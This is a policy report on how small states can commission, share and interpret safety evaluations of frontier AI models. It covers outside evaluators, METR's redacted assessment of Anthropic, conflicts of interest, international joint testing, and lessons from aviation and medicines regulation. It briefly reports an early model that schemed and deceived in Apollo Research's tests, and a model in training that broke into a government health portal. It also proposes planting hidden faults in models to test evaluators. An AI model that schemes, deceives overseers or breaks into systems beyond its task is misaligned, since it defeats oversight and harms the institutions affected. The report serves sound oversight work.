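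The ministry's staff also have to judge the evaluation method, preferably before they sign the contract. If they agree to ten attempts and later find they need 96, they will have to pay again. The contract should also give them the logs, or they will have only the contractor's summary to rely on.

Finally, the ministry has to make the decision itself. An evaluator can report that a model took over the network in four attempts out of ten, but whether hospitals should disconnect their suppliers for two weeks depends on what the hospitals would lose and what the law allows, and a minister has to answer for the result. Contractors can do almost everything else, including building the test network, eliciting the model's capabilities and running any laboratory studies.

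### Who tests frontier models, and who pays them

The best-known outside evaluator is METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that examined Opus 5.5. It studies whether AI systems could escape human control or speed up AI research. According to its website, METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it model access and free tokens. It works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

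Apollo Research, based in London, tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 that had schemed and deceived in Apollo's tests, and Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Irregular, which tested Kimi K3, is a security company backed by venture capital. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

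Donors, developers and governments all pay for outside evaluations, and the payer usually influences what the evaluator examines. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided into six lots. Five covered risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. A contractor hired this way works for the regulator, which can set the questions. But a contractor that has also worked inside a developer may know things it has promised not to tell the regulator.

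The terms of access can differ greatly even between one evaluator and one developer, as METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows.

| METR's work | Evidence it used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release, September | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 business days of model access | Could review and edit, and METR approved the final text |
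| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not already public |

METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic for its summary on Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests of its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and say that Anthropic made no redactions. The November assessment drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted a great deal from it. A report may have no redactions simply because the evaluator saw little that was secret.

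### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research gives governments less time to prepare for each new model.

METR examined Anthropic's records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks over eleven weeks, slightly more than the 24 that the staffing estimate allowed for repeating tests in four domains on one model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

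METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its public evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval does not include. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

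Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and say whether a finding depended on the missing material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

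A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares the company's August report with private data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating research. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. One of the company's indicators came to 1.97. The public wording was literally true of that indicator, but readers would hardly have guessed how close it was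 to 2.

### What a government could conclude from the public version

The public version supports a conclusion about whether Anthropic's research is speeding up and roughly by how much. An outside team with unusual access found a large acceleration, and Anthropic says it broadly agrees. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company was preparing to sell shares and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

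An outside evaluator's rough estimate of how much AI progress has sped up is enough for some decisions. Suppose a ministry reviews its emergency rules every six months and wants each review to cover as much progress as before. If the pace of progress has doubled, it should review them every three months. If the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, the interval should be about four and a half months, and if it has tripled, two months. The ministry could choose three months now and adjust later, since an unnecessary review does little harm.

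The public version is less useful for deciding whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Suppose Anthropic's progress rose from one unit a month to two, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra unit. Total progress has doubled, but AI alone would have raised it only to 1.8, so whether this crosses the threshold depends on how one reads it. METR's baseline was also a period in which Anthropic may have been unusually slow, which would make the increase look larger.

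Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A specialist could therefore learn a lot from the public text. A less careful reader might have seen only the summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

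Even an expert could not recover the redacted evidence on whether the acceleration in AI progress will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, understands from the report that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis. Outsiders also cannot easily check the trend using public models. Mowshowitz thinks that those models alone fit a single jump in ability, and that the scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more convincing. A government planning several years ahead would therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about whether the acceleration will continue.

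Members of the British parliament have tried to get the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full text and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, said that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is sound, but the committee would also need someone who could interpret training metrics.

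A government can make access to the evidence a condition of the outside evaluators' work, so that it doesn't have to ask for it afterwards. At a minimum, two of its own specialists should be able to read the unredacted report in a secure room and tell ministers whether it supports the public conclusions.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens that may be worth millions of dollars. SE Gyges adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came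 through a programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

METR's record is the best reply to doubts about whether outside evaluators are independent. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. In November, METR again criticised the company's account. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess.

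METR could also be biased towards overstating the danger. Many people who fund or join AI safety organisations worry about fast progress, and may be quicker to accept evidence of it. An official therefore can't correct for METR's ties by assuming that the true danger is greater than METR reports. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one only because they expected to.

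Staff size matters less for a narrow question than SE Gyges suggests, since two and a half people produced a useful answer in eleven weeks. They could not have watched everything Anthropic did, and a government should not claim that such a team could.

SE Gyges is right, however, that METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, whereas a bank can't remove the supervisors who work inside it. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, and METR could only report this. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Since October, six METR employees have had workspace and equipment inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but the company can still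 require some redactions.

Governments can fix part of this by choosing and paying the evaluator themselves. But they still need either the developer's consent or a legal power like the EU's to get the evaluator access to the developer's models.

### Auditors and accreditation

In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of them as a pledge to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor usually checks whether a company followed its own procedures, while an evaluator tests the model, so a company could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model.

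Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what counts as a good result. Because the companies do the hiring, a foreign government that receives such an audit should ask who set its scope and what else the auditor sells. Accenture, for instance, formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its own clients, which gives it a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. When financial auditing faced this problem after Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors.

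Accreditation would spare each government from vetting every evaluator. Accreditation bodies already check whether medical and chemical laboratories have competent staff, sound equipment and documented methods. AI testing is harder to accredit because experts still disagree about which methods are sound. In its 2025 plan for AI assurance, the UK government therefore favoured starting with certification for individual professionals. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has instead proposed four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's unverified claims. These levels would help officials distinguish an evaluation based on ten days with a model from one based on eleven weeks inside the company.

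Any accreditation scheme should test evaluators' results as well as their paperwork. Medical laboratories regularly receive test samples whose contents the sender already knows. An AI scheme could do the same by training 20 hidden faults into an open-weight model and asking the evaluator to find them. If the evaluator found 12, its true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 36 and 81 per cent. Even that wide range would give a ministry more information than a certificate. A good machine learning engineer who is independent of the evaluator would have to plant the faults, and the faults would have to change every year so that evaluators could not learn them.

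### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows how delegation can fail even under a strict law and an experienced regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner, but it lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. As first designed, it worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off repeatedly.

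Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but few understood the final version. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. The panel thought the FAA's engineers would probably have looked more closely if they had known the details. Boeing assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, but congressional investigators found no sign that the company had told the FAA. Boeing later admitted in a legal settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

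A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

The comparison with AI is limited because Boeing paid the people who checked its planes, whereas METR takes no money from Anthropic, and no AI model needs a certificate like an airliner's. But the FAA had far stronger powers than any AI evaluation body, including the power to ground every MAX in the United States. Even so, it did not clearly understand what it had delegated, and it had approved a design that changed while others were checking it.

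In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules by requiring the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the checking of a new safety-critical feature. A ministry that buys AI tests could similarly review the evaluator's assumptions about attackers and defenders before testing begins. It should also require notice of any later change to the model or its safeguards, and keep someone on staff who can tell when a change is large enough to invalidate the old result.

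## Can states pool their evaluation capacity?

A small state that does not want to depend entirely on hired evaluators can share the work with other states. In the staffing estimate, a team that tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control has 11 people, eight of them specialists. Four countries working separately would need 44 people. If each country tested for one of the four dangers on behalf of all, it would need two specialists and would still need its three other staff, making 20 people in total. Each country's computing bill would fall from about £960,000 a year to £240,000.

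The saving depends on how reliable the partners are. If each partner delivers on time nine times out of ten, a country receives all three reports it is waiting for on time 73 per cent of the time (0.9^3). Assigning each danger to two countries raises this to 98 per cent, because a country then waits for only two reports, each with a backup. But every country would need four specialists instead of two.

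States can pool their work in three main ways. In a network, national bodies share methods and sometimes run tests together, while each keeps its own staff and makes its own decisions. A regional body employs people to test models for all its members, and may also act on the results on their behalf. Under reliance, a government uses another state's assessment when it makes its own decision, which requires no joint institution.

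### The international network of institutes

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya was the last to join. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement but were not initial members in their own right. The statement set no specific goals. CSIS expected members to save money by not repeating each other's research, but warned that working together also takes staff time.

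The members had very different resources from the start. CFG reported in 2024 that Canada had promised its institute C$50 million over five years and that the EU had found €46.5 million to set up the AI Office, while France and Japan had published no clear figure.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with the UK as coordinator. The network dropped "safety" from its name but kept the same members. China is still not a member, although Chinese companies make many of the open-weight models that members most want to test.

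The network has since produced mainly guidance. The principles in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* include stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting enough for others to repeat it, and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members had not agreed on how much to reveal about dangerous abilities. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide for evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a French paper for evaluators with limited resources, whose advice a ministry with three staff could follow immediately. The paper recommends working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

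### Three joint tests

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cyber | Singapore; UK for cyber |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Two as general agents and two in cyber tests, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 in the tests of leaks and fraud |
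| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests; cyber benchmarks | Data leaks, fraud, hacking |

The pilot showed how easily expert testers can get different results from the same test. Teams from the three leading institutes gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, a set of school maths problems. Singapore's team first measured a score of 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for the British and 96.4 for the Americans. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams then compared code and logs, and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. A ministry that received only the first score could not have known that the original set-up had raised the model's apparent error rate from 3.8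 to 10.1 per cent.

On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The Americans got the highest score because they spent more time on their instructions and let the model reason before answering. Neither approach was wrong, since a higher score is more useful for judging what a determined user could achieve, while a lower one may be closer to what a casual user would see.

For the language exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Singapore's institute ran them all, an AI judge marked the answers, and people in the participating institutes checked the marking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards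 were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. In Kiswahili, Malay and three other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The results come from a single run with few human markers, so small differences between languages mean little.

The agent exercise tested models that could use tools, such as software for handling customers' data. In English, the models behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the tests of leaks and fraud, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best average in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. The highest rate in the earlier chat tests was about 99 per cent, but the tasks and models were different, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. One AI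 judge disagreed with human markers about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were too lenient.

Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million led to almost no additional successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for better models, and confirmed that it didn't in a later study with a limit of 50 million tokens. A small member that had copied the 2.5-million limit into its procedures would have started underestimating new models within about a year.

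These exercises show that states can agree on how to test models, but they did not examine whether states can share an early warning. The named models were already public, most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and the members were more interested in the methods than in the models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, who studied all three exercises, had found no later one by October 2026.

More recently, members have worked in pairs. AISI and its American counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after the model's release. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions a joint test with Korea on 12 realistic tasks, in which agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled the data. Two institutes that already trust each other can agree on the wording of a report much faster than ten institutes can.

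### What smaller members contributed and learned

Kenya marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers in the language exercise. In the agent exercise it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. It argues that contributing to a test does not enable a country to run its own, which also requires control over computing, model access and scoring.

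Poverty does not fully explain the division of work, because Canada has no recorded model runs either. It is unclear from the published reports whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of others, and the sources differ on who the leaders were. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a leader of the agent exercise, while Adan and colleagues record only a supporting role for Japan.

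Kenya learned from the agent exercise that the AI judges were least reliable in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu, which it could hardly have found out by reading American system cards. If the Kenyan health ministry buys an automated safety test of a medical chatbot, it should therefore pay Kiswahili speakers to check the scoring.

A country can take part before it has an institute. Australia joined the language exercise nine months before it announced one, using researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The Australians ran the Mandarin tests themselves on a slightly different set-up, so they gained practice that Kenya apparently did not.

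Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the testing. The testing need not be expensive. At UK AISI's average cost of $10 per cyber attempt, running Kenya's ten tasks ten times each would cost $1,000. Adan and colleagues also describe an evaluation of African ultrasound scans that ran on a single consumer graphics card in Spain. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but none had a recorded role in the analysis, so something other than a lack of hardware kept them out.

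### What EU members get from the AI Office

The EU has gone furthest in sharing the work, because the AI Office can both test a frontier model and demand changes from its developer. A member state such as Latvia does not need its own lawyers to obtain documents from OpenAI. Member states can also use experts from the EU's scientific panel to support their own enforcement, sometimes for a fee. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk AI system and cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

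National authorities still supervise most of the products built on these models, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires each country to give them enough permanent staff who understand AI. It also leaves national security to the member states. If the AI Office found that a model could take over hospital networks, it could demand tighter filters from the developer, but the Latvian authorities would have to decide whether Latvian hospitals should disconnect their suppliers. To decide, they would need staff who could tell whether the network used in the test resembled a Latvian hospital's.

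The AI Office's safety and compliance units had 71 people in the summer of 2026, fewer than three for each of the 27 member states. If each state had its own team of 11, they would need 297 people in total. But member states also share the AI Office's delays. The office had not publicly opened a formal evaluation by November, so a member state worried about a model that month would have had to find its evidence elsewhere.

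### Other regions

Other regions have agreed on principles and plans, but none has a publicly known regional body that tests frontier models.

| Region | What governments have agreed or set up | Closest thing to a testing body |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Voluntary guides from 2024 and 2025, and political backing in 2025 for a regional AI safety network | Singapore's national institute |
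| African Union | A continental AI strategy from 2024 | Kenya's national institute |
| Latin America | Ministerial declarations, including those of Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024 | National universities and agencies |
| Nordic countries | New Nordics AI, a centre that promotes the use of AI | The EU AI Office, for Denmark, Finland and Sweden |

ASEAN probably has the easiest route to a working joint body. Singapore's institute already has staff, a free testing platform called Moonshot, and experience running tests in Malay. Other members could send it specialists and test cases in Thai or Vietnamese before negotiating a treaty.

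A new continental institution can take years to set up. The African Union adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, the treaty took effect in 2021 after enough countries ratified it, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. At the same pace, an AI body started now would have a director in about 2032. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that none had all three of permanent staff, a mandate for several years and its own computing. Kenya's institute has the staff and the mandate, so giving it computing would be a quicker way to start.

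Latin America has no member in the international network, and the two later exercises included neither Spanish nor Portuguese. The region could fill that gap itself with open-weight models and a few universities. The Nordic countries have similar institutions and have long worked together, but New Nordics AI exists mainly to help businesses and public services use AI. Turning it into a testing body would require different staff.

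### A coalition of middle powers

After the US restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, people who advise governments on AI gathered at the British High Commission in Ottawa and discussed a coalition of middle powers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that some wanted a new authority over AI companies, separate from the US and China and perhaps led by Canada. One adviser doubted that Canada had any influence on its own, saying that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Carney had reportedly agreed that the US could lead a coalition. The advisers spoke anonymously, and their proposals were not a government plan.

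More practically, Woodward and Rogoyski propose that small and middle powers build shared regional capability as well as negotiate guarantees of access. A coalition would have more to offer in these negotiations than any one member. Ten countries could, for example, make their government purchases from a developer conditional on early access for a shared testing team. The US government could still forbid the developer to provide that access, so the coalition would be most dependable for testing open-weight models and for work that needs only published evidence.

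### The Paris Call's shared alerts

On 9 November 2026, France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

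The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, one of President Macron's three priorities according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that G7 governments had also discussed incident sharing earlier in the year, and that France had brought in partner countries such as Kenya, India and Brazil. The call sets no deadlines, and the French group CeSIA told The Next Web that the call has no means of enforcement.

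Europe's older food alert system has deadlines that the promise lacks. When an EU country finds a serious danger in food that other members may need to act on quickly, it must notify the European Commission within 48 hours, and the Commission has 24 hours to pass the alert on. An AI alert could follow the same timetable. It should name the model and version, describe what happened, and state whether attackers could repeat it and which defences work. Each country would also need a duty officer available at any hour who can tell a serious alert from a minor one.

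Even a weak promise may be useful to a small state. The state can ask the companies that signed it for a named contact and a deadline, and a company that refuses will have to explain what it meant by signing.

### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines regulators have shared difficult technical assessments for decades. A company with a new cancer drug can apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) once for the whole EU. The agency's main committee has members from every EU country, Iceland and Norway. It appoints one member as rapporteur, whose national agency leads the assessment, and a member from a different country as co-rapporteur. Their teams examine the company's data, and the rest of the committee questions the findings. The committee votes within 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission can then license the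 drug in all member states.

Small agencies can take part in an assessment without leading it by contributing specialists to a team from several countries. The EMA pays for the work from company fees. The system also survived Brexit, which removed the UK, one of its strongest members. The EMA transferred responsibility for more than 370 medicines from British assessors to other national agencies.

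Outside the EU, many regulators use reliance. Under guidance that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2021, a regulator may give significant weight to another regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. The regulator should confirm that the product is the same, read the assessment and consider whether local conditions differ, because a vaccine that works in trials in Norway may spoil in a clinic without reliable refrigeration.

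Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines together in 2013, and other southern African countries have since joined. The assessors discuss each application jointly, but every country issues its own licence. This arrangement may suit AI better than the EU system because it requires no shared legislation or central agency.

| What makes reliance work for medicines | How far it carries over to AI |
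|---|---|
| The product is the same everywhere | Two governments can check that they have identical copies of an open-weight model. With a closed model, they depend on the developer to tell them about changes |
| Regulators can share the full assessment | Logs may contain attack code or company secrets |
| Companies must submit data before they can sell | Most governments have no such power over a model |
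| Regulators have long agreed on how to run trials | The international network finished its first guide in 2026 |
| Company fees pay for the work | Governments or donors have to pay |
| A few months' delay is usually acceptable | An open-weight model with similar hacking skills may appear within four to seven months |

If a committee took the 210 days that the EMA allows, it could finish testing an AI model after an equally capable one had become available to everyone. A pool of AI testers would have to agree on its methods, lead countries and secrecy rules before a model arrives, so that it could spend the available weeks on testing.

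### Secrecy and access

The most dangerous findings are the hardest to share, because a report on whether a model helps with a nerve agent may contain instructions for making one. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. That is sensible for a public report, but a government about to order its water companies to take expensive measures needs more detail. It could place a security-cleared biologist in a partner country's institute for a year. The biologist could read the evaluation logs there and tell ministers at home whether the logs support the conclusion, without sending the details back.

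A developer's permission for AISI to test an unreleased model does not automatically extend to other states, such as Kenya, and AISI may have promised not to discuss the results. An access agreement could state that named partners will receive the conclusions within 48 hours. This would be easier to negotiate than access for every partner, because the model would stay where it was.

Ten countries that depend on one member's access can all lose it at once, as the American hold on AISI's testing in September 2026 showed. A pool should therefore include at least one member that gets access in a different way, such as the AI Office, which can use its legal powers. It should also keep some staff working on open-weight models.

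### Fair shares and different priorities

If one member publishes its results for free, the others have little reason to pay for tests. The UK has paid for much of this testing. Small states cannot match its budget, but they can contribute work that the UK would find hard to do itself. Kenya's fraud tasks are one example, and a Nordic country might contribute a realistic model of its hospital network. Members could write down what each country will contribute over the next two years and require six months' notice from any country that leaves, so that the rest have time to replace its specialists.

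Members may also disagree about how to act on the same result. Suppose a joint test leaves a 32 per cent chance that a model can take over a power company's network. In one country, as in the earlier decision rule, urgent patching is worthwhile above 10 per cent. In another, old equipment means that power stations must be shut down for patching, which costs €20 million to prevent €40 million in losses and so is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. Only the first country should order the patching. If the joint report only called the model "unacceptable", one of them might make the wrong choice. The report should therefore give the evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and let each government decide what to do.

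### Someone at home who can disagree

Pooling can spread a mistake to every member. If Singapore's first maths score had been the only one, all ten members would have used a number more than six points too low. A pool can guard against this by having a second country repeat any test that might lead to drastic action. The repeat should use separately written code, because two teams that run the same faulty program will get the same wrong result.

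Members also need the ability to reject a shared conclusion. Many countries allowed the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In the US, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, kept asking for better evidence of its safety, and it never went on general sale there. More recently, authorities around the world accepted the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the plane's second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded it before the American regulator did.

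China and the EU could act without repeating the whole certification because their officials knew enough about aircraft to see that two similar crashes within five months made the old certificate doubtful. In the four-country pool, each country has specialists in only one danger. A country that tests for cyberattacks would have nobody to question a partner's finding that a model cannot help with a virus. It would need to borrow a biologist from a public laboratory for a few weeks a year and give them the logs.

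## How far can a small core team get?

A country that relies on borrowed biologists and its partners' logs still needs permanent staff to arrange the loans and read the logs. The cheapest option is a small core team of government specialists who mostly judge evidence that others produce. Supporters argue that a few good people can prevent many expensive mistakes and get their country into joint work that it could not do alone.

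### The argument for a few good people

Supporters believe that most of the harm from weak oversight occurs when nobody asks an obvious question. The charity Good Ancestors made this kind of argument to the Australian treasury. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) says that effective oversight requires technical ability inside government, and cites the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme for finding overpaid welfare benefits.

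Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Their average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and demand money back. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people this way. An official who asked how the formula treated people with irregular work could have found the fault with simple arithmetic.

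A few specialists can also teach others to ask such questions. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that training he developed with one colleague has reached over 400 civil servants. The courses cover only the basics, but many mistakes in reading evaluations are basic.

Another argument is that a small team no longer has to write its own testing software, because AISI and others give theirs away.

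Supporters also think a few respected experts will get their country included in work led by larger states. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, wrote in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that an institute would give Australia "a seat at the table" and make it less dependent on others. He warned that states have used such dependence as a bargaining chip in other areas of security.

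Events have partly supported him. In May 2026 Australia's new institute signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts that cover test methods, expertise and intelligence on risks. Canada's institute is also small, and in October the UK agreed to regular exchanges with it on frontier capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two governments will use intelligence channels for sensitive reports, but they have promised only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

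Australia had good relations with other institutes but no reliable channel of communication with the companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI told the government only in September, by writing to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australia's institute was already testing frontier models by then.

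### What the proposals would buy

Good Ancestors proposed spending A$8 million to A$50 million a year on an Australian institute. The government chose A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, slightly below that range. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations, April 2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, asked for up to A$100 million a year.

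The last column of the table assumes that half of each budget pays for staff, at A$200,000 per post, which is about the same as the £100,000 in the earlier estimate.

| Plan for Australia | Cost per year | Main purposes | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute as funded | About A$7.5 million | Test models, support regulators, take part in international work | 19 |
| Good Ancestors | A$8 million to A$50 million | Build technical oversight, meet international commitments, support an industry in AI assurance | 20 to 125 |
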